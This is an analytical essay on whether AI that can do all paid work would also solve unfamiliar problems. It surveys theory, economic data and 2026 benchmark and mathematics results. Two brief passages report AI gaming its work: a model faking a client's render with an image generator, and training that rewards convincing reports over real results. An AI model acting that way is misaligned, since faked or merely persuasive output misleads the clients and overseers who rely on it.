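The theorem's result depends on weighting every arrangement of prizes equally. If prizes tend to come in clusters, a searcher who has found one will do better than chance by trying the box next to it. But almost no possible arrangement has a pattern worth exploiting. Fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a plain list of what is in the boxes. Since every arrangement counts equally, the theorem's average is almost entirely over problems without patterns.

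The problems people face are full of patterns. Objects stay where they are, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works for money and for molecules. A system that exploits such regularities can be good at a huge range of real problems while doing worse only on problems that hardly ever arise. The Legg–Hutter weights are one way to express the assumption that problems are patterned, which is why some agents can score higher than others on that measure despite the theorem. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to an AI that has learned the right regularities, though this doesn't show that any particular AI has learned them.

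### Problems that no program can solve

Even an ideal computer cannot solve some problems. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always get this right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

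In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses this to argue that a "universal problem solver" is impossible if it must solve every problem. If it only has to solve problems in some restricted range, Majumdar thinks the phrase is just a new name for competence in a bounded domain. The second claim seems too harsh, because a bounded domain can still be enormous. A system that could learn every science and every trade would deserve a special name even though it couldn't solve the halting problem.

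The impossible problems also don't affect the comparison with humanity. Unless human thinking does something no computer can, people can't solve the halting problem either, no matter how many work on it. Genewein and colleagues list the halting problem among the limits on superintelligence, along with Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

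Majumdar argues, more usefully, that a claim of generality is incomplete until it specifies a range of tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and how much time, memory and computing the system may use. He proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. For example, if the standard is success on 95% of tasks and an AI manages exactly 95%, it fails as soon as the tasks it can't do become slightly more common. But the AI would be nearly as useful as before, so results like this partly reflect the choice of a sharp cut-off.

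He also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide for every system whether it is AGI. Tests on a sample of unfamiliar problems can still provide strong evidence, just as a driving test does without covering every road.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly a leading AI researcher at Meta, published their case against generality in February 2026. They cite the no free lunch theorem, but most of their argument is about limited resources. They argue that a system that uses a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over an unlimited number. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialized systems could.

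They allow an exception for a broad system with specialised parts, which might keep up with the specialists if it sent each task to the right part. Many large language models already work roughly like this. The exception matters for the inference because even a collection of specialists could be a general problem solver, if it can produce a new specialist when a new kind of problem turns up.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which requires something very similar. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They deliberately leave "useful" undefined, so the range of tasks is still open. They object to the word "general", but a system that met their definition would be a general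 problem solver in the sense that the inference requires.

### Are people general?

The dispute between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, which became public in December 2025, was partly about that word. LeCun had already objected to the term AGI in a talk in Paris because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized" (transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He then called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

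Hassabis thought that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program) and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any real system must specialise somewhat because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

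LeCun replied in the paper with Goldfeder that a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious. People feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program.

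Hassabis is right about what is possible in principle, but "enough time" can be very long. A patient person with paper and a pencil can carry out any program by hand, but at ten seconds a step, the billion steps a computer runs in about a second would take more than 300 years. Humanity's joint performance is always relative to a stated amount of time, so an ability that takes centuries to use contributes little to it.

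The chess example is weaker than it looks, though, because people invented both chess and the programs that beat Carlsen. If using one's own inventions counts, humans have become very good at chess. LeCun is right that human brains are poor at most conceivable tasks, but Hassabis is also right that they have coped with many tasks evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum physics. Only Hassabis's point bears on whether something can solve the problems people care about.

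### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. He argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Any computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can run. Deutsch thinks that, similarly, any mind that can create new explanations can understand any subject. If an explanation is too long for people to hold in their heads, they can write it down or use a computer. On his view, any other mind of this kind, including an AI, could differ from a human one only in speed and memory.

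If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which could do intellectual work that people can't do at all, is impossible. An AI that could create explanations would be a general problem solver, and whether it outperformed humanity would depend on its speed, its memory, and the number of copies.

A serious objection is that he leaves out the method. If two people with the same eyesight, speed and memory look up a name in an alphabetical list of a million entries, one who reads from the top needs 500,000 looks on average, while one who keeps halving the list needs about 20. Finding an explanation is also a search, over a far larger space, and two minds with identical hardware might differ by much more than this in how well they guess where to look.

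Deutsch could answer that the slower person can learn the better method, so the difference is never permanent. But someone has to discover that method first, and a human brain may not be able to carry it out quickly. Whether a research project meets a ten-year deadline could depend entirely on this difference in speed. Universality in Deutsch's sense concerns which problems a mind could eventually solve, so we can infer very little from it about which ones the mind will solve this decade.

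### The standard for the rest of the argument

From here on, a general problem solver is a system that can learn to solve unfamiliar problems over the range that people care about.

A problem is unfamiliar if the system has not already learned a solution and its developers did not prepare it for that kind of problem. LeCun likes a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (from The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). He wants to see new problems solved without any prior training, which is stricter than necessary, since human scientists train for years before they solve anything new. A system may study, practise, run experiments and use tools, as long as the time and help it needs count against it.

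The range includes problems that nobody pays for and problems that nobody has thought of yet, but it excludes the patternless problems that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over. It doesn't have to match the range of problems humans can currently solve. Curing Alzheimer's disease is in the range, and so is proving a conjecture that only a dozen mathematicians find interesting.

A general problem solver is at human level if it does about as well on such problems as a capable person with the same time and help. A system that needs a million worked examples of each new kind of problem falls short, even if it becomes better than any person at every kind it has practised.

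## Test whether skill at all paid work carries over to new problems

A general problem solver has to be able to learn, whereas the definition of economically general AI covers what a system can already do. The best reason to accept the first step of the inference anyway is that learning and discovery are part of many people's jobs. Laboratories pay researchers to answer open questions, companies pay engineers to invent things, schools pay teachers to pass on skills, and AI companies pay people to prepare training material for machines. An AI that does all paid work at least as well as people can do these jobs too.

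### Research as paid work

Suppose a new fungus starts killing cocoa trees in Ghana. Nobody specializes in this fungus yet, so no list of jobs includes treating it. But plant pathologists already identify unfamiliar diseases, chemists develop fungicides, breeders look for resistant trees, and agricultural colleges teach farmers whatever treatment works. An AI that could do all these jobs could develop the missing expertise much as people would.

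The same reasoning works for other problems. Either workers in some occupation already have the skill a problem requires, or someone has to develop it, which is also work people are paid to do. The AI might still fail, but so might the professionals, and a human-level general problem solver only has to do about as well as a capable person.

The engineer Eric Drexler gives a detailed version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single mind. A service is a task that a system does for a client, such as translating a contract or designing an aircraft. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services" because it would eventually cover almost every task, including developing new services. He breaks that task into smaller ones, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting ways to meet it, building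 and testing a system, and upgrading it after people have used it. If AI can do all of these, someone with an unfamiliar problem can order a new service much as companies order new software today.

Drexler treats general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He stated the conclusion in his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "Automated service development is general intelligence".

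Drexler argues that AI could develop the services because AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the word "all". Drexler himself expected that deciding which range of designs an automated search should explore would need human insight for some time. An AI that was excellent at searching, but only where people told it to, would do most of AI research and still be unable to develop a really new kind of service.

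Holden Karnofsky's version requires AI to do much less of the economy's work. It wouldn't have to cut hair or sell houses, for example. He coined the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, with some AIs writing papers while others checked them for errors, judged whether the ideas were original, or managed the rest. People are paid to do all of this work, so economically general AI includes PASTA by definition.

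In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers full automation the weakest point of his wider argument that this could be the most important century in history. He concedes that AI might automate 99% of research and still make much less difference than he expects, because the last 1% could hold up everything else. For example, AI might propose experiments that it cannot run. He replies that explosive growth may only require full automation of a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, robots and space probes. That may be a good reply about growth, but it doesn't help much with the first step, because saving the cocoa trees requires plant pathology, which an AI that can only make solar panels does not have.

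### Two systems with the same score

Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, which creates a problem for his own argument. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being competent. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve problems brilliantly. In people, learning and competence usually go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version of it.

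Suppose that two AI systems can each do the same 1,000 paid tasks perfectly. The slow learner needs six months of training data, made by people, for every new task. The quick learner needs only a written description. If 30 new tasks appear each year, evenly spread, then

tasks behind = new tasks per year × years needed to learn each one

so the slow learner is always about 30 × 0.5 = 15 tasks behind. The quick learner is never behind. Both still score 100% on the original list.

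Updating the list would hardly reveal the difference. After ten years there are 1,300 tasks, and the slow learner can do about 1,285 of them, or 98.8%, but none of those that appeared last month. An investor might reasonably ignore the 1.2% gap, though it is the only part of the score that matters to someone with a new problem.

A commenter on the post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* agrees with the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that the mark of AGI is working out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than already having many skills. Another commenter suggests that an AGI should be able to do every computer task as well as the median person who has had a month of training. The slow learner fails both tests on any new task, despite its perfect score on the old ones.

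The obvious fix is for the slow learner to make its own training data. People are paid to do this, so economically general AI should be able to do it too. Suppose five of the six months are spent writing examples and one is spent training. If AI workers write the examples ten times as fast, the system no longer needs people, learns a task in a month and a half, and is only about four tasks behind.

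Writing training examples works well when somebody can work out the right answers. If a country introduces a new tax, AI accountants can read the law and produce thousands of correct tax returns to learn from. But nobody can write worked examples of how to cure a disease that has no known cure. The system would have to do research, which means guessing, running experiments and learning from the results. If the experiments take five months, writing faster would not shorten them.

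The slow learner also struggles with problems that arise only once. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers had less than four days to get the crew home. A system that needed six weeks to learn the task would have been too late to help, and learning it afterwards would have had little value.

Six months is not a long time for a human to learn an occupation, though. Training one surgeon takes about a decade, whereas one round of AI training can serve every copy of the AI. An AI that learns slowly but makes its own data might therefore outdo people whenever a new occupation needs a large workforce, and still do worse than them on a problem like Apollo 13.

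Real systems fall somewhere between the two learners, and it is hard to compare them fairly with people. The reporter for Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* had to log 50 supervised hours of driving to get a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Drexler describes developers of self-driving cars collecting millions of miles of experience a day. But a teenager has also spent about 16 years seeing, moving and learning how other people behave. The relevant comparison is how much extra practice a person and an AI system each need after a broad education.

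*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models what happens when an AI can't learn during a task. In the model, a project consists of many decisions. The AI handles the familiar ones, and a person has to handle the novel ones. If 10% of decisions are novel, people must make 100 of the decisions in a project with 1,000, and 1,000 in a project with 10,000. A better AI reduces the percentage, but the human work still grows in proportion to the project's size.

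If the AI learns as it goes, so that the chance that the next decision is novel falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, people would make an average of only about 7.5 decisions in a project of 1,000, and 9.8 in one of 10,000. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely reason the model's pessimistic conclusion would be wrong. The model cannot show that economically general AI would need people, because it assumes that only people can handle novel decisions. But it does show how much the number of human decisions depends on whether the AI learns during the work.

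### How quickly paid work changes

Thirty new tasks a year is an invented number. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of the real rate. It uses the index of job titles with which the US Census Bureau classifies the jobs people write on their census forms. The Bureau adds a title when its staff see it often enough and consider it distinct. "Airplane designer" appeared in the 1950 edition, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

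Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and estimated that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These figures are approximate because the Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues instead assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them.

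An AI that could do every job in the 1940 index and never learned anything else would therefore have covered only about 40% of employment by 2018. If the change was steady, new work replaced about 1.2% of the remaining old work each year. In a list of 1,000 equally common tasks, about 12 would be new each year, so the slow learner would be about six tasks behind, or about nine at the rate for professionals.

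Counting new job titles overstates how much there is to learn. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but people had been recommending wine in restaurants long before. Solar electricians, who got their title in 2018, share most of their skills with other electricians. On the other hand, the historical rate comes from an economy in which people had to learn every new job. AI that sped up invention might also make new work appear faster.

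The data also qualify Togelius's view that people respond to automation by finding new valuable work. Autor and colleagues matched US patents with occupations and found that new job titles tended to appear where inventions improved or extended what an occupation produced. Inventions that took over workers' tasks did not predict new titles. So people may well keep inventing jobs, but a job lost to AI won't necessarily lead to a new one in the same field.

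### Problems nobody pays for

A disease that affects 200 people may have no researchers working on it, because no company could recover the cost of developing a drug. An AI could do all paid work without ever having worked on such a disease.

But money influences which problems professionals choose more than it influences which skills they use. A biochemist who develops diabetes drugs would use many of the same methods on the rare disease, and so would an AI that can do the biochemist's job. The AI's owner would only have to pay for the computing.

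We can be less confident about problems that no profession yet deals with. Autor and colleagues note that Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census, and that both had become "Inventor, aeroplane" by 1910. The jobs of 1900 did not include aeroplane designer, but they did include mechanic, engineer and professional inventor, so an AI that could do them all would have had most of the skills the Wrights needed. Its owner might never have asked it to build an aeroplane, but that concerns how people would use the AI and is only a weak reason to doubt its ability.

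### Problems with slow or missing feedback

An accountant whose figures are wrong usually hears about it within months, but an engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste will never find out whether it lasts 10,000 years. This difference matters for AI because developers often train a system by rewarding good results, which is much easier if a computer can check the results quickly.

Liang illustrates the difference with a formula for the human effort each decision requires. With the paper's assumed values, a project in which 30% of decisions are novel needs 0.08 units of effort per decision if software can check everything, and 0.37 if it can check nothing. The numbers are only illustrative, but a new algorithm that has to pass a set of tests is easier to hand over to a machine than a new product strategy.

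The best reply is that people lack feedback too, and professionals get paid to find substitutes for it. Aircraft engineers test models in wind tunnels before anyone flies. Cancer researchers measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting years to compare survival. An AI that does these jobs as well as people do must be equally good at finding substitutes.

This reply is sound if the AI really is that good, but that is hard to tell. An employer can compare an AI's report on a nuclear waste store with an engineer's report, but can't compare how the two stores will perform in 10,000 years. Training that rewards convincing reports could produce an AI that is better at writing reports than at designing stores. People might then declare the AI economically general when it isn't, and expect it to solve problems it can't.

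### Noticing that there is a problem

A hospital pharmacist notices, without being asked to look for a pattern, that three patients with the same odd rash all take the same new tablet. Checking the link is then routine, but an AI that fills every prescription correctly might have missed it. Even an AI that learns new tasks quickly needs a description of the task, and somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can describe it.

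But people are also paid to notice things. Auditors look for fraud that nobody has reported, epidemiologists look for outbreaks, and scientists choose their own questions. Watching for side effects is part of the pharmacist's job, so an AI that can do her whole job can do that too.

Whether this settles the question depends on whether the AI is tested on tasks or on whole occupations. An AI that takes over a pharmacist's job for a year has to notice for itself what needs doing, but a test on 1,000 described tasks doesn't require this because the tester has already identified the tasks.

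### Putting the parts together

An AI could also be good at every part of a project but bad at combining them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows this in small language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each skill was a short block of learned numbers placed before the model's input, while the model stayed the same. One skill moved digits one place to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

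No model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy on the combined answer when both blocks preceded a single input. Average accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 100% when the researchers ran the model twice and applied the second skill to the first result.

Even skills that worked together could depend on the particular versions they had trained with. On two of the models, median accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% and from 95.3% to 0.5% when the researchers replaced the original partners with separately learned versions of the same skills, although each replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own. Similarly, a thousand specialised AIs could each do well on a separate exam but do badly together on a joint project.

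Writing down the intermediate result solved most of the problem in this experiment, and organisations do something similar when an architect gives drawings to a builder. But *When Skills Fail to Compose* told the models which skills to use and in which order, and nobody can supply that order for an unsolved problem.

Some tasks may not divide neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) uses his own essay on Drexler as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo also expects that combining specialised services for a new task would require a broad understanding of the world, which those services may all lack.

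But companies pay chief engineers, film directors and principal investigators to combine other people's work, often on projects without precedent. Economically general AI has to do these jobs too. If it can lead the design of the first aircraft of its kind, it can combine specialists' work on a new problem. Success in separate technical jobs would be much weaker evidence of that ability.

### One problem solver or many

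Economically general AI may consist of many systems, so the first step also depends on whether they can count together as one problem solver. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that they can. They think the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, a coordinating agent has to write a financial report. It asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the revenue figures and a third to analyse the trend, then combines the results. None of the agents could have produced the report alone.

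Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect a patchwork: a specialised agent is often cheaper than a single model that can do everything. The patchwork could become general slowly as people add skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Rohin Shah's *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report, likewise treats the services as generally intelligent together once they can create new ones.

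Ngo doubts that such a collection would keep up with a unified system. People use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks, so he thinks it would be more efficient to merge services that need similar abilities. A merged system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would not need retraining for each one. This argument is about which design works better, and Ngo accepts that an AGI could have separate parts. He objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how they fit together.

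A collection of AI systems should count as one problem solver if it can choose its specialists, create missing ones and combine their work without help from people. MIRI's "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, fails this test unless it includes something that can build new programs. The problem solver should not have to be a single mind, since the comparison is with humanity, which is also a collection. Tomašev and colleagues would still recognise a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hired people for narrow tasks but set the goals and coordinated the work itself. That is reasonable for many purposes, but those people's work has to count as help.

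The answer also affects how many AI workers there are. If it takes a coordinator and 200 specialists to handle unfamiliar problems as well as one capable person, the whole group counts as one general worker, which costs as much to run as the parts each problem needs. A forecaster who counted them as 201 general workers would greatly overestimate the AI workforce.

### Which definition makes the first step valid

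The slow learner could get a perfect score without being a general problem solver only because the list contained separate, known tasks. Paid work includes research, and every research project is partly new. A researcher starts with a question and some background reading, without waiting six months for other people to prepare examples of the answer. A system that needed such examples for every project could pass a test on running standard experiments and summarising papers, but it could not do the whole job as well as the researcher.

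The first step is therefore valid for economically general AI if "all work" means whole occupations, including research, as skilled people do them. Such an AI can find a problem, learn what it requires, and combine the results about as well as a capable professional. Other definitions of "all work" support the step less well or make it trivial.

| What the AI can do | Does the first step follow? | Reason |
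|---|---|---|
| Most paid work | No | The missing part may include research |
| Every task on a fixed list | No | The AI may need people to prepare it for each new task |
| Every whole occupation that exists when the AI arrives | Yes, at human level | Research and invention require handling new problems |
| Every occupation, including all future ones | Yes, but mostly by assumption | The definition already requires the AI to learn new work |

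Ngo describes a plausible future in which AI does most work but the first step fails. AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously, but people would still have to handle cases unlike any the AI had learned from.

A forecaster who defines economically general AI as AI that can do whole occupations can treat the first two premises of the inference as nearly certain. If the other three are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the joint probability rises from 33% to about 51%. But the forecaster must also use a later date for economically general AI, because whole occupations are harder to automate than a list of tasks. Combining the higher probability from this definition with the earlier date from the task-based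 one would make the conclusion look much more likely than it is under either definition.

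## Compare AI results on paid work with results on unsolved problems

As of December 2026, no AI can do every whole occupation, so nobody can test the first step by giving new problems to an AI that can, but a weaker test is already possible. If paid work and new problems require the same ability, AI should improve at both together, and a system that still fails at ordinary jobs should make no progress on problems that no expert has solved.

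### Paid work

The best-known test of AI on paid work is GDPval, which OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations. One task asks for a stage plot for a touring band, a one-page drawing that shows venue crews where every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker goes. Graders compare the AI's file with a professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the first results, in which the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of 220 tasks. In later results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

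The newest GDPval ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from late November 2026, compares AI models only with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, against 1600 for a fixed reference model. By the usual Elo formula, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons. Because no professionals are rated, the ranking can't show how far AI has moved beyond 74%.

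Even a perfect GDPval score would not mean that AI could take over the 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In the stage-plot task, for example, the AI is told that the drummer sings, doesn't use in-ear monitors, and wants a loudspeaker at about the 10 o'clock position. A working technician would have to ask the drummer for these details.

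Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 whole projects collected from freelancers on the job site Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

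AI does much worse on this test. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score is 15.8%, which Claude Fable 5 reached in July 2026. Less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%, so progress is fast, but the leading AI still failed about five projects in six. One client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom with photorealistic pictures of it, but GPT-5.5 built a crude model and faked the picture with an image generator. The test excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, so whole occupations are probably even harder for AI.

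Part of the difference between 74% and 15.8% may be that a client rejects a project if any important part of it is wrong. If a project had ten important parts and an AI got each one right 83% of the time, it would get all ten right in 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, of projects. AI should then fail more often on longer projects, which usually have more parts, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. AI can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

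In software, how long a task takes a person is a better guide to its difficulty. METR gives AI agents software tasks and fits a curve that relates their chance of success to how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts this horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best models since then have exceeded the test's range, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

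The data are weakest for the longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one possible correction would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

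METR timed people who were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day and a half of an employee's work. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thinks someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, or 72 minutes for a 12-hour task. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, which is unusual for paid work.

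On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success therefore doesn't mean that two attempts will usually be enough. An employer could run the model several times on the tasks with mixed results, but would still need a person for those at which it always fails.

### Problems nobody had solved

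On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians have long had a good estimate of how many prime numbers there are below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. Someone who knew only the results on paid work would hardly expect AI to beat every mathematician in the world at anything.

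The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The proof passed several checking programs within a day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the checks also confirmed that the code states the actual Riemann hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

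Few people had expected this so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. There are seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize.

Claude did not work alone, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, argues that it couldn't have. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. In Alpöge's own account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and then moved the search to one that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial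 suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic described how someone had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result that nobody had asked for, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a number theorist check it. A new theorem is impressive for a failed attempt, but it doesn't come close to settling the hypothesis.

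Marcus is right that the proof is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, because Alpöge's guidance counts as help by the standard for a general problem solver. But mathematicians had been able to work together for 167 years without finding a proof, so Claude must have added something that no human collaborator had.

The Riemann proof was one of several such results in 2026. Williams lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model settled in May, and the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, which OpenAI solved in September. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

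AI, sometimes with an expert's guidance, has now done more on several famous problems than all earlier human effort. People may not have been far behind on the Riemann hypothesis, though. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a 940-page manuscript that Masullo himself says is far from ready. If he can repair it, one person will have proved the hypothesis soon after Alpöge and Claude did.

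People also sometimes want more from a solution than a proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who hoped it would give them new ideas for other problems still have 17 million lines of code to understand.

### Inventing a method

AI has shown much less originality when researchers asked it to improve software and AI models. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making software run faster or improving a small AI model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution and a program that scored every improvement. The models had between 2 and 12 hours, and each tried every task three times. They were good at this work, and their code usually ran. But of the 252 best solutions,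 one from each model for each task, only three used a new approach. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

Many good engineers also rely on existing ideas, and the scoring program gave no extra credit for originality, so the models may have been capable of new ideas. But the study shows that an AI can score high on research tasks almost entirely with old ideas, which makes such scores poor evidence that it could replace a researcher.

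The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet started, come closer to measuring how well a system learns. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.0% on the second and 99.9% on the third. The best earlier model in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

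This is good evidence for the second premise, that skill at known work carries over to new problems. An AI that needed thousands of worked examples of each game, like the slow learner described earlier, could not have done it. But the games are small, every action produces an immediate response, and the designers made sure each game has a solution. Someone looking for a better way to train AI has to pay for each experiment and can't be sure one exists.

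Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in September that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. After the Riemann proof, it is hard to say that AI only speeds up what people could do anyway. The complaint about creativity is more plausible given what Li and colleagues found, although they finished their tests in July, before OpenAI released Astra.

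### One ability or several

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common a general factor. If a similar factor explained most of AI performance, models better at mathematics would usually be better at office work too.

Agüera y Arcas gave Musser a reason to expect this. He thinks predicting the next word is a special task because it requires so much knowledge of the world, and that a model that has mastered language can go on to do an open-ended range of other things. In people, brain damage can destroy language and leave mathematics intact, but he sees no such clear separation in language models.

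The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to support him. It combines results from 40 benchmarks into one score, which Wiblin reports has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. But benchmark results can be combined into an index whether or not they have a common cause. They can also rise together simply because AI companies work on all these skills and spend more every year. Comparing models from about the same time partly avoids this problem.

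OpenAI lists scores for five models from 2026 on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and AutomationBench. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and AutomationBench tests whether an AI can carry out office procedures in business software.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% |
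| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, where 1 means the scores rise perfectly in step and 0 means no linear relationship. The apparent moderate support for a general factor depends entirely on Astra, which is best at both. Without Astra, the correlation is about −0.2. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are equally good at the mathematics, but Fable 5.1 does almost twice as well at the office work. Five models are far too few to measure a general factor, but they are enough to show that mathematical skill is a poor guide to office skill among today's best models.

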